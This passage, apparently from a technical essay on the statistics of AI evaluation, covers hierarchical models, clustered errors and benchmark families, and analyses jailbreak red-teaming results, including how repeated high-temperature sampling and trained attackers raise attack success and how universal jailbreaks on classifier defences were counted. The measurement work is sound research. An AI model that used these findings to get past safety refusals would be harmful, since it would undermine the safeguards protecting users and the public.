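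The simple estimate does badly because of the requests with no successes. A request with a true rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts. The simple estimate then assigns it no chance of ever succeeding, but its real chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 86%. The beta method uses the other requests to estimate how many of the requests with no successes have a small positive rate, as in the hierarchical model of item writers.

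The distribution of p can also change which attack method looks stronger. In one comparison, the method with the lower success rate on a single attempt overtook the other by the fifteenth attempt.

Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe the chosen set of requests under a particular attack method, target and judge. If the requests change, the parameters and predictions may change. An evaluator who fits the model to 159 requests about one kind of harm has no estimate of α for another kind.

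The beta shape is a further assumption, which passed their statistical tests in 9 of the 12 combinations. The combinations that failed tended to have too many requests with rates near 0 or 1. If some requests can never succeed, the true success rate levels off below 100%, whereas the beta model always rises towards 100%. Feng and colleagues give a version with an extra parameter for the share of invulnerable requests. The data do little to determine this parameter, as with Haldane's prior after 200 failures. A large invulnerable group would cause overestimates of success, but the remaining errors in their experiments were mostly underestimates.

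The tests stop at 1,000 attempts and cover only one benchmark and two models, neither among the most capable. They are good evidence for predicting the results of ten times as many attempts of the same kind. Predicting the results of a million attempts would require trusting the shape of the distribution far beyond what the experiments checked.

### One-shot and best-of-many rates

Published studies sometimes compare one method's best-of-many rate, the share of requests with at least one success in many attempts, with another method's one-shot rate, the share that succeed on a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its new method and 31% for an older one. The 89% counted a request as a success if the response that a scoring model chose as the most promising of 392 succeeded. The 31% came from one response per request. With 392 attempts,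 a request with a p of 1% succeeds at least once 98% of the time, so we can't tell from the two rates which method is more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve by sampling 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings of temperature and similar controls. The one-shot rate was about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature.

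Raising the temperature hardly changed the mean of p, the probability that a single attempt with a given prompt succeeds, but it did change the distribution of p across prompts. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically zero to a small positive rate. A one-shot rate cannot be converted into a best-of-many rate without knowing this distribution. For example, the one-shot rate is 20% both when p is 1 for a fifth of the prompts and 0 for the rest, and when p is 0.2 for every prompt, but the best-of-49 rate is 20% in the first case and over 99.99% in the second.

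In another experiment, they sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B, an older model, 50 times each at a very high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study reported 31% for one response per prompt, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods when each could make about 50 attempts. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Still, much of the apparent advantage of elaborate methods may come from the number of attempts, and a fair test would give plain repetition the same number.

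### Judge errors over many attempts

Repeated attempts can also inflate the measured success rate when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a system never complies with harmful requests, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of its responses as successful attacks, independently each time. With one attempt per request, the measured success rate would be 1%. With 50 attempts, it would be 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. If the judge's errors all fell on the same 1% of requests, the rate would stay at 1%. So the distribution of errors across requests matters in the same way as the distribution of p.

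Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how far judges can disagree. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, none of their judges found a success. With 100 responses per request, a judge that only checked for standard refusal phrases found successes for all 50 requests, while a language model applying written criteria found them for half. The phrase check counted some incoherent or off-topic responses as successes because they contained no refusal. The language model's 50% may also include mistakes, but it suggests that a single refusal is weak evidence that a system will keep refusing.

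Some evaluators ask the judge for several verdicts on the same attempt. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, lowered measured success rates by 12 to 24 points. The reduction disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, because the judge then repeated its first verdict, and repeated verdicts cannot reveal a mistake.

Repeated verdicts are correlated, even when they vary, because they come from the same judge and concern the same response. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compares two ways of estimating how often a judge wrongly accepts an answer. Intervals from a binomial model, which treats repeated verdicts as independent once the true label is known, missed the value calculated from human labels in all 42 settings. Intervals from a *beta-binomial* model, which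 lets the acceptance rate vary between answers, contained it in 31 of the 42. An evaluator can use repeated verdicts to measure a judge's inconsistency, but needs human labels to detect an error that the judge makes every time.

### Agent runs that vary more than the binomial model allows

Buran and Čadek reported in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026) that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially with agents. They began with a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of success depends only on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. A beta-binomial version, which adds one parameter for the extra variation, fitted much better on both a mathematics benchmark and a benchmark for tool-using agents. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but the simpler methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

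This need not conflict with the finding of Bjarnason and colleagues that coding agents' scores varied less than the binomial formula predicts, because the two comparisons use different baselines. Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation in a total over 500 tasks, which the formula overstates because it treats all tasks as equally hard. Buran and Čadek compare the results with a model that already allows for the difficulty of each task.

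Their finding has at least two possible explanations. Some agents may be better or worse at particular tasks than overall ability and difficulty would predict. Repeated runs of one agent on one task could then still be i.i.d., but the simpler model's estimate of p would be wrong. Alternatively, runs made together may share conditions, such as a slow website or a heavily loaded server, so that p changes from one session to the next.

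The second kind of variation can be large. Suppose an agent succeeds on a task 80% of the time when a website is working well and 20% of the time when it is slow, and each state is equally likely on any given day. Its average success rate over many days is 50%. The number of successes in ten runs has a standard deviation of 1.6 if each run is on a different day, as the binomial model predicts, but 3.3 if all ten are on the same day.

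The ten runs on one day are exchangeable, and their results would not cast doubt on the i.i.d. model. As with the two system versions, an evaluator can learn how much p varies only from runs under other conditions, in this case on other days.

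## Items written by one team in related groups

Ten agent runs on the same day share the state of the website. Items in an evaluation set can share a template, a source text, a topic or a writer. A group of items with a shared origin like this is called a *family*, and outcomes are usually more alike within a family than across families.

### How a shared origin makes outcomes correlated

Suppose a program generates 20 arithmetic questions from one template, changing only the numbers. If the system misreads a phrase in the template, it will probably get most of the questions wrong; otherwise, it will probably get most of them right. The system answers each question in a fresh conversation, so no answer affects another. The outcomes are still correlated because they all depend on how the system reads the template, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance.

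Questions about one passage are correlated for the same reason. A system that confuses two people in the passage may miss every question about either of them. Writers also repeat habits across items on unrelated topics, such as using a favourite kind of trick question or making the correct option the longest. In red teaming, one person's attempts form a related group if that person keeps reusing the same few ideas.

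The earlier result on covariance gives the size of the effect. Each family has its own unknown success rate, so the covariance between two items in the same family equals the variance of that rate across families.

### Partial exchangeability and the hierarchical model

Outcomes are *partially exchangeable* when reordering them within families never changes their joint distribution, though moving them between families may. Suppose family A has three items and family B has two. The results 110 in A and 01 in B must be as probable as 011 in A and 10 in B, but not necessarily as probable as 111 in A and 00 in B, even though the total number of successes is the same.

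De Finetti extended his theorem to this case in 1938. If each of F families could continue endlessly, the outcomes behave as if someone drew a whole list of success rates, p₁ to p_F, from one mixing distribution μ and then generated each outcome independently at its family's rate. A record with k₁ successes among the n₁ items of family 1, and so on, has probability

∫ p₁^k₁ (1 − p₁)^(n₁ − k₁) × … × p_F^k_F (1 − p_F)^(n_F − k_F) dμ(p₁, …, p_F).

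If μ puts all its probability on lists of equal rates, this reduces to the original theorem. If the rates are independent under μ, results from one family are no evidence about any other. An evaluator who wants to predict results on new families needs a μ under which the rates can differ but are dependent.

The usual choice is the hierarchical model described earlier for items by different writers, with families in place of writers. It requires the families' success rates to be exchangeable too, so that swapping two whole families of the same size would not change any prediction. If the team could also keep producing families endlessly, the theorem applies a second time, to the rates themselves, and gives the model three steps:

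1. The team's habits and instructions determine a distribution G of family success rates.
2. Each family receives its own rate, drawn independently from G.
3. Each item in the family succeeds with that rate, independently of the others once the rate is known.

### The loss of precision

Suppose a benchmark has N items in families of m each. Every outcome has variance σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the team's average success rate. Two outcomes in the same family have correlation r, and outcomes in different families are uncorrelated for a given team.

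Each item has m − 1 relatives and a covariance of rσ² with each of them. Adding these covariances to the N separate variances gives the total score a variance of Nσ² + N(m − 1)rσ², and dividing by N² gives

variance of the average score = σ²/N × (1 + (m − 1)r).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is the *variance inflation*, which survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing N by this factor gives the effective sample size. The earlier formula for n equally correlated outcomes is the special case in which all items belong to one family.

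If a benchmark has 500 items in 25 families of 20, with r = 0.3, the inflation is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, and the effective sample size is 500/6.7, or about 75. If the system scores 70%, the binomial formula gives a 95% margin of 4.0 points, but the correct margin for new families by the same team is about 10.4 points. A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. With an average rate of 70%, it means the families' success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points.

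The same 500 items give very different precision when the team divides them differently:

| Families | Items in each | Inflation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.0 | 500 |
| 250 | 2 | 1.3 | 385 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 227 |
| 25 | 20 | 6.7 | 75 |
| 5 | 100 | 30.7 | 16 |

Adding items to existing families soon helps very little. With 25 families and r = 0.3, the effective sample size cannot exceed 25/0.3, or about 83, however many items each family contains. A team that has written five items from each of its 25 templates has an effective sample size of 57, and another 375 items from those templates would raise it only to 75. Writing those 375 items from 75 new templates, five from each, would raise it to 227.

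When families differ in size, m is the sum of the squared family sizes divided by N, an average that gives large families more weight. If one of the 25 families has 260 items and the others have 10 each, this average is 140, the inflation is 42.7, and the 500 items give about as much information as 12 independent ones.

Red-team records are often this uneven. In the 2026 competition with 464 participants, 50 people accounted for about 88% of the activity. If that share applies to the 271,588 attempts, the average number of attempts per participant, weighted by each participant's attempts, is at least 4,200. Even a correlation of 0.01 between attempts by the same person would then multiply the variance by at least 43 and reduce the effective sample size to about 6,300 at most.

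All these calculations concern new families. An evaluator who only wants to know how the system does on further questions from the same 25 templates can treat the templates' success rates as fixed. Variation between templates then no longer adds to the margin of error, which falls from 10.4 points to about 3.4 for the 70% score, slightly less than the binomial margin of 4.0.

### Estimating the correlation from the scores

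An evaluator does not need to guess r. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences that measures the correlation within families directly. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each score, adds up these differences within each family and squares each family's total. The standard error is then

√(sum of the squared family totals) / n,

where n is the number of items.

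In a small example, the system gets 5, 4, 1 and 0 items right in four families of five. The average is 50%, or 2.5 right answers per family, so the families deviate from it by 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5, and the squares of these deviations add up to 17. The clustered standard error is √17/20, or 20.6 points, while the binomial formula gives 11.2. If every family had 2 or 3 right answers, the items' deviations from the average would almost cancel within each family, and the clustered standard error would be much smaller. The method doesn't require families of equal size or a single value of r.

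Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The last column of this table gives the effective sample size calculated from their ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Families | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 1.88 | about 710 |
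| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

For MGSM, the ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between two translations of the same problem. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage and a correlation of roughly 0.09, so ignoring its families does little harm. Two reading benchmarks can therefore need very different corrections. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading comprehension are probably too narrow.

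The evaluator has to group items at the right level. If the 25 templates came from only five source texts, the source texts should be the families, because templates from one text may also succeed or fail together. The method also tends to underestimate the error when there are few families, since it has to learn how much families vary from those few. (With no successes at all it returns zero, as the binomial formula does, and the evaluator needs another approach.)

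Miller advises evaluators to publish the number of families next to the number of questions. Evaluators who run a pilot on part of a benchmark to estimate its variance should draw whole families, because items drawn individually would include few related pairs from which to measure the correlation.

### One team is a single draw

Items written by one team can form a family, just as items that share a template or passage can. The team's members follow the same instructions, copy the same examples and send their items to the same reviewers. Another team with the same assignment might have written harder questions or chosen different topics. For someone who wants to know how a system handles such questions in general, the team is one draw from the possible teams.

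The hierarchical model then needs another level, at which each team receives its own average success rate. Outcomes now share different things depending on where they come from:

| Pair of items | What they share | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | Team and family | Variance between teams + variance between families |
| Different families, same team | Team | Variance between teams |
| Different teams | Neither | Zero |

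If one team writes F families of m items, the error of its score as an estimate of the average across teams has variance

V(team) + V(family)/F + V(item)/(F × m).

More items shrink the last term and more families shrink the last two, but nothing the team does can shrink V(team). If the teams' average rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin for the 25 families of 20 items rises from 10.4 points to about 22. Even with unlimited families from the same team, the margin would still be almost 20 points.

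The team's data also cannot be used to estimate V(team). The system might average 70% on every possible team's items, or its averages might range from 50% to 90% across teams, with this team's happening to be 70%. The 500 outcomes have the same distribution in both cases. Similarly, a million attempts on one of two system versions reveal that version's success rate but not the other's.

If we enter all 500 items as one family, the clustered standard error is zero whatever the scores are, because differences from the average always add up to zero over a whole data set. Software that reports this figure without a warning would make the result look certain, even though the data give no information about other teams.

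Comparing writers within the team helps only a little. It shows how much scores vary between people who share instructions and reviewers, but scores could vary more between teams, whose instructions and reviewers also differ.

The remedy is to commission several teams, even if each writes fewer items. Suppose five teams each write 100 items and the system scores 62%, 70%, 74%, 58% and 81%. The average is 69% and the standard deviation between teams is 9.2 points. With only five teams, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives a margin of 11.4 points for the average across teams. For a prediction of the score on a sixth team's 100 items, the margin is about 28 points. These margins are wide, but they are based on measured variation between teams, which the evaluator would have had to assume with 500 items from one team.

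### MMLU's 57 subjects

The largest worked application of de Finetti's theorem to a benchmark is Lin and colleagues' June 2026 analysis of MMLU, the multiple-choice test. They ran six small open models on all 14,042 questions. The questions fall into 57 subjects, such as abstract algebra, and the subjects fall into four domains: science and technology, humanities, social science, and other.

Lin and colleagues use a hierarchy in which each subject is a family. Given the model's success rate on a subject, its outcomes on that subject's questions are i.i.d. The success rates for subjects within a domain are exchangeable. They treat the four domains as fixed because four are too few to show how domains vary.

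Success rates differ widely between subjects. Gemma 2 9B scored 39.0% on its worst subject and 95.3% on its best. To check whether such differences were stable, Lin and colleagues split each subject's questions at random into two halves. For each model and domain, they then calculated the correlation between the subject scores on the two halves, which would be near zero if the differences were only luck. Averaged over 500 random splits, the 24 correlations ranged from 0.659, for the smallest model in science and technology, to 0.946, for Gemma 3 4B in the humanities.

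These correlations are good evidence that subjects differ in difficulty for a given model. They don't show that subjects are exchangeable with those the benchmark left out, and Lin and colleagues don't claim this. They also don't reveal smaller groups of related questions within a subject, such as several from one old exam paper.

To estimate the uncertainty of the average subject score, Lin and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to the subject rates in each domain and combined it with a bound on the item-level noise. The table compares their 95% half-widths with those calculated by treating all 14,042 outcomes as i.i.d. The last column is a simpler calculation from their published figures, 1.96 times the standard deviation between subject scores divided by √57.

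| Model | Average subject score | i.i.d. items | Hierarchical bound | Simple calculation from subject scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 46.5% | 0.82 points | 3.29 points | 2.5 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 0.83 | 4.79 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.5% | 0.82 | 5.20 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 0.82 | 4.01 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.5% | 0.75 | 5.26 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.4% | 0.72 | 4.70 | 3.2 |

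The hierarchical half-widths are four to seven times the i.i.d. ones, but part of that difference comes from the method. Lin and colleagues use a concentration inequality, which guarantees at least 95% coverage under the model, so the intervals are usually wider than necessary. It multiplies the square root of the variance bound by 2.72 instead of 1.96, and the bound itself overestimates the variance. The figures in the last column, which are fairer to compare with the i.i.d. ones, are about three to five times as large.

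Even so, on the simple calculation, the 14,042 questions estimate Gemma 2 9B's success rate on new subjects only about as precisely as 470 independent questions would. For an evaluator who cares only about these 57 subjects, the variation between them does not matter, and the i.i.d. half-width is not too narrow.

Both calculations leave out any influence shared by all the subjects. One project assembled all of MMLU, so its curators' choice of sources and difficulty level could have raised or lowered scores in every subject together. Lin and colleagues note that their theory can include a shared factor above the domains if someone supplies its variance, but a single benchmark gives no way to estimate that variance.

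### Why a random subset can still estimate the full score

An evaluator can save money by running only a random subset of the 14,042 questions. The subset's score estimates the full MMLU score much more accurately than one might expect from the hierarchical half-widths.

Let n be the size of the subset and N the size of the benchmark. In an exchangeable sequence with unknown success rate p, the subset's average is p plus some noise and the full average is p plus different noise, so p cancels when we subtract one from the other. In the difference, each chosen item has weight 1/n − 1/N and every other item has weight −1/N. These weights add up to zero, so anything that raises or lowers the expected score on all items equally has no effect on the difference.

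With the shared term gone, Lin and colleagues can bound the error using only n and N. With probability at least 95%, the subset's score lies within

√((N − n)/(2nN) × ln 40)

of the full score. For 5,000 questions out of 14,042, this is 1.54 points, at about 36% of the cost of a full run. For 1,000 questions it is 4.14 points. The bound is conservative. When Lin and colleagues calculated the actual errors of random subsets of 5,000 for their six models, 95% of them were within 1.1 points.

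The subset has to be random, since the first 5,000 questions of a sorted list could have a different expected score from the rest. With random selection, the guarantee hardly depends on the hierarchical model, because a classical inequality for draws without replacement gives practically the same bound for any fixed list of results.

A random subset of the questions estimates the success rate on new subjects nearly as well as the whole benchmark, because the unknown term shared by questions in the same subject remains either way. If the evaluator ran 5,000 random questions instead of all 14,042, Gemma 2 9B's margin of error would grow only from about 4.0 points to about 4.2. The evaluator would do better to spend the money saved on questions in new subjects.

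### Close variants of one question

A team can deliberately write items in families to test whether a system that answers one question correctly can also answer a slightly different one. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models this way on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as one seed question plus three variations in wording, objects or layout.

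The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, on which a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly four times each. On this measure the five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

We can compare this result with what different kinds of dependence would produce for a model that is right 97% of the time:

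| Assumption about the 16 answers in a family | Families passed |
|---|---|
| All 16 are independent | 61% |
| Tries at one prompt always agree, but variants are independent | 89% |
| All 16 always agree | 97% |

The observed 85.8% is far above 61%, so errors clearly cluster. But it is close to the middle row, which means repeated tries at the same prompt could account for nearly all of the clustering. The averages don't clearly show that a top model that fails one variant is especially likely to fail the others. To settle this, an evaluator would need to see which variants failed in each family.

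Clustered error bars have become easier to find since Miller's paper. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), Kelly and colleagues calculated their intervals with a *family-clustered bootstrap*. This method randomly draws 136 families from the benchmark's 136, allowing repeats but keeping each family whole, then recalculates the score. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how much the score would vary with a different set of families. A model that passes 85.8% of the 136 families has a margin of roughly 5.9 points, even though it answered 544 prompts several times each.

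The bootstrap cannot correct for how the team chose its questions. A seed question qualified only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. The benchmark's families may therefore be exchangeable with other families that pass the same filter, but not with the simple questions people ask every day. Because the filter removes questions that all five models got right every time, 96% to 98% probably understates the top models' success on everyday questions.

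Exchangeable items must have equal success rates, but models can do worse on rewordings of a published question than on the original. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that rewording MMLU questions lowered accuracy by 7.0 points on average across six models, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. It attributes much of the drop to the models' familiarity with the original wording, which may have been in their training data. An evaluator should therefore record which item in a family is the original and analyse it separately.

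### Families that nobody labelled

Templates and passages are easy to record, but items can also be related in ways the dataset does not record. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, looked for such relations in the scores of 8 to 14 models on each of four benchmarks. They compared prompts according to which models succeeded on them.

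Siska and colleagues tested whether the similarities could be due to chance by shuffling each model's results across the prompts. Shuffling keeps each model's average the same but removes any tendency for models to succeed on the same prompts. On several measures, though not all, the real results were more alike from prompt to prompt than the shuffled ones.

This is weaker evidence of families than it may seem. If the prompts were i.i.d. draws from a large pool of mixed difficulty, most models would still pass the easy ones and fail the hard ones, so the real table would still differ from the shuffled tables. The test shows that models tend to pass and fail the same prompts, which can happen even when the prompts are uncorrelated with each other for any one model.

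Siska and colleagues also gave the prompts unequal weights. Some weightings based on groups of similar prompts moved a model by as many as five places in the ranking. With 100,000 sets of random weights, scores on three of the benchmarks changed by up to 10%. But the random weights are equivalent to a standard way of simulating i.i.d. sampling. With 1,200 prompts and a score of 70%, sampling noise alone would put the highest and lowest of 100,000 simulated scores about 11 points apart. The 10% change does show that scores on small benchmarks are imprecise, but correlation between prompts isn't needed to explain it.

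Their most useful result for an evaluator comes from ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, for which people had written down why a model got each prompt wrong. Prompts with similar explanations got noticeably similar results, but prompts with similar text did not. For instance, two passages about unrelated topics could both require the model to add up figures. Grouping items by topic or wording would put these prompts in different families, so the evaluator might also need to label items by the skill they require.

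### Tables of items and models

Each calculation so far has concerned one model. When several models answer the same items, the results form the response matrix described earlier. Outcomes in the same row are correlated because they share a model, and outcomes in the same column are correlated because they share an item, so it would make no sense to shuffle all the cells together.

The natural symmetry is weaker. If the evaluator has no information that distinguishes the models or the items, the joint distribution should stay the same when we reorder whole rows or whole columns. David Aldous and Douglas Hoover proved the counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for such tables around 1980. Any table that could extend endlessly in both directions behaves as if the result of model i on item j were

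Yᵢⱼ = f(a, uᵢ, vⱼ, wᵢⱼ),

where f is a fixed function and all the other letters are independent random numbers. The number uᵢ belongs to the model, vⱼ to the item and wᵢⱼ to that one cell, while a is common to the whole table. For 0/1 results, this means that each model and item have a success probability that depends on a, uᵢ and vⱼ, and that the cells are independent once these numbers are known.

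If one team wrote all the items, the effect of its choices on every score is part of a. A table contains only one value of a, so adding models or items to it does not reveal that effect. When the items come in families, the columns are only partially exchangeable, and each family needs an additional random number. The same applies to rows when several models come from one developer.

#### Item response models

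The theorem leaves the function f completely open. *Item response models*, the kind that Buran and Čadek took from educational testing, specify it. In the simplest, the Rasch model, each model has an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is

1/(1 + e^(b − θ)).

In the Rasch model, an AI system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly and a 27% chance for an item of difficulty 2. Testers can use statistical models like this to estimate ability from a few well-chosen items or to find items with unusual response patterns.

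Item response models usually make three assumptions: only one ability affects results, results on different items are independent once ability is known, and higher ability never lowers the chance of success. Families of related items violate the independence assumption, because a model's results on two questions about the same passage remain correlated even when its ability is known. Modelers often add a separate effect for each family to account for this correlation.

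Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether stronger models do better on each item. They ran six Qwen3 models 20 times on every item, ordered the models by overall performance and flagged items whose success rates departed from that order by more than chance would explain. At a threshold that should flag at most about 5% of items that follow the order, they flagged 8.2% of items in MATH (mathematics problems), 31.8% in MMLU and 56.3% in GPQA (graduate-level science).

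A flagged item may have a wrong answer key, or it may require knowledge that a weaker model happens to have. The share of items flagged also depends on which models are in the table. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Hu and colleagues flagged 3.8% of the items when the models came from one family and 28.1% when they came from several developers. A single ability score is evidently too simple for benchmarks like GPQA, and using it to predict results on new items will give predictions that are more uncertain than the fitted model implies.

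### Comparing models on the same items

Evaluators often care more about whether one model beats another than about either model's score. That comparison is much more precise when both models answer the same items, because item difficulty largely cancels. The shared term cancels in the same way when a random subset is compared with the full benchmark.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 independent items. Both are right on 325, only A is right on 25, only B is right on 45, and both are wrong on 105. A scores 70% and B scores 74%. Treating the two scores as separate measurements gives B's 4-point lead a margin of error of 5.6 points, so the lead could be luck. A paired analysis, which Miller recommends, subtracts A's result from B's on each item and calculates the margin from those differences. The difference is zero on 430 items, and the margin falls to 3.3 points, which is smaller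 than B's lead.

For items in families, the evaluator can apply the clustered formula to these differences. The differences are often less correlated than the scores, because a passage that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Their correlation still affects how many items a comparison needs. In one of Miller's examples, an evaluation needs 969 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time. With families of 20 questions and a within-family correlation of 0.1 between differences, that number would be inflated by a factor of 2.9, to about 2,800.

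Some results tables have missing entries, so not all models can be compared on every item. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that adds problems over time. The LiveCodeBench table of 72 models and 1,055 problems is 88.8% full, because older models ran on just the first 713 or 880 problems. If the later problems are harder, comparing plain averages favours the older models. The evaluator should compare two models only on the problems that both attempted.

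Pairing also partly protects the comparison from a single team's choices. If a team writes unusually hard items, both models' scores fall and the difference may barely change. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gives some support for this. It paraphrased benchmark questions and concluded that benchmarks may compare models reasonably well but overestimate their absolute performance.

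The protection fails when a team's items are harder for one model than for another. In *Humanity's First Exam*, every seed question had to be one that at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI failed. Those five models, and later ones that share their weaknesses, may score worse than other equally capable models. In a paired analysis, that disadvantage would look like a real difference in ability. Measuring its size would require items chosen without those five models.

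## Order effects when attackers learn and defenders patch

Sorting outcomes into families still treats the order within each family as irrelevant. In a red-team campaign, order usually carries information, because attackers see which earlier attacks worked and developers may patch against them. Order can matter for four reasons, and each conflicts with a different consequence of exchangeability.

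| Cause | Consequence of exchangeability that fails |
|---|---|
| Attackers improve | Every position has the same chance of success |
| Defenders fix what attackers found | In an endless sequence, a success never makes another success less likely |
| Writers move from easy ideas to hard ones | The first part of a list is like a random sample of the whole list |
| Testers stop or publish according to the results | A record is as probable as any reordering of it |

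Dependence on the past is not by itself a violation, as Pólya's urn shows.

### A success rate that rises

If attackers improve steadily over 400 attempts, from a 1% chance of success on the first to 5% on the last, they succeed 12 times on average. An evaluator who sees 12 successes reports a rate of 3%, with a binomial interval from 1.3% to 4.7%. The next attempt has about a 5% chance of success, which is outside the interval.

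The 3% is a good estimate of the average rate over the campaign, but the total number of successes doesn't show that the rate rose. The variance of the total is 11.6, almost exactly what the binomial formula gives for a constant rate of 3%. The rise is visible only in the order of the successes, which average 1.5 in the first hundred attempts, then 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 in each hundred after that.

A better formula for the interval does not solve the problem. Wilson's interval, which is more reliable for small counts, runs from 1.7% to 5.2%. It includes 5% only because 400 attempts leave it so wide. If the same rise were spread over 4,000 attempts, the interval would run from about 2.5% to 3.6%, and the evaluator would be more confident of a rate that no longer applies.

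What to expect from the next 400 attempts depends on who makes them:

| Next 400 attempts | Expected successes |
|---|---|
| The same attackers, still improving at the same pace | 28 |
| The same attackers, no longer improving | 20 |
| New attackers who start at 1% and learn at the same pace | 12 |

The pooled 3% gives the right forecast only in the last case, where campaigns can be exchangeable even though the attempts within each one are not.

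### Learning in recorded campaigns

The clearest evidence of learning comes from attackers that are language models. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewarded successful attacks and so made them more likely. After each of 24 training updates, Tava scored 208 new attacks against the original defender. In a run where the defender never changed, 4.3% of attacks succeeded before training, 61% after 12 updates and 67% after 24.

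Over the first half of that run, attacks that resembled an earlier success on the same request did about 13 percentage points better than the rest. The attacks also grew more alike, and in the last four rounds of training, between 80% and 92% of them began with the same four words. As with items from one template, each later attempt probably added less information than an early one, so the effective sample size grew more slowly than the number of attempts. Tava ran each version of the experiment only once, and another run could give quite different figures.

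*IH-Challenge* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, also found that a trained attacker's success rate rose against a fixed defender, but more slowly when a second model checked the defender's responses.

Human competitions show a less regular pattern. In the 2026 competition with 464 participants, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts on every model, so the overall success rate changed little. Several models had periods with a higher success rate, mainly between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found an effective approach and were reusing it. One participant contributed all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical successes.

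A flat average does not show that the attempts were exchangeable. Participants could switch between models and scenarios whenever they liked, so moves to harder targets might have offset individual learning. A burst of successes after a discovery also makes neighbouring attempts more alike than distant ones, which exchangeability rules out. One model's successes levelled off for a while because its online service had become unreliable.

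Learning can also distort comparisons between systems. The larger competition in 2025 introduced new scenarios in four weekly waves, and OpenAI's o3 model joined late. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated o3's success rate, presumably because participants had already practised on other models.

### Patches and negative dependence

Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time until the first success, after which the developer fixes the weakness and the rate falls to 2%. The first two attempts both succeed with probability 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%. The second attempt succeeds 9.2% of the time overall, so if the two were independent, both would succeed 0.92% of the time. The covariance is therefore −0.0072, and because it is negative, these attempts cannot be the start of an infinite exchangeable sequence. Even the pair alone is not exchangeable, since a success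 followed by a failure has a probability of 9.8% and a failure followed by a success has a probability of 9%.

Attempts can be positively correlated even when defenders patch. In the earlier case, testers have one of two versions, with success rates of 10% and 50%. If each fix cuts the rate by a quarter, the correlation is still positive, because the first success is evidence that the testers have the weaker version, and this outweighs the effect of the fix. The attempts are not exchangeable, because a success followed by a failure has a probability of 20%, while a failure followed by a success has a probability of 17%.

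Anthropic has published results for successive versions of its defence against *universal jailbreaks*, attacks that work on most harmful questions in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as a serious vulnerability if it draws sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Defence | Queries by red-teamers | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
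|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Replacement | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The developers built the replacement after finding two kinds of attack that the earlier system missed, and the rate of discovery fell by half. The fall could be luck, because if the true rate had stayed the same, there would be about a 25% chance that two or fewer of the first 15 vulnerabilities would be found in the second campaign, even if the discoveries were independent.

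The first two defences also protected different language models, and Anthropic changed the questions and bounty terms for the third. The pooled rate for all three campaigns is 13.4 vulnerabilities per million queries, which may not describe any of the systems. No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the third system, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort.

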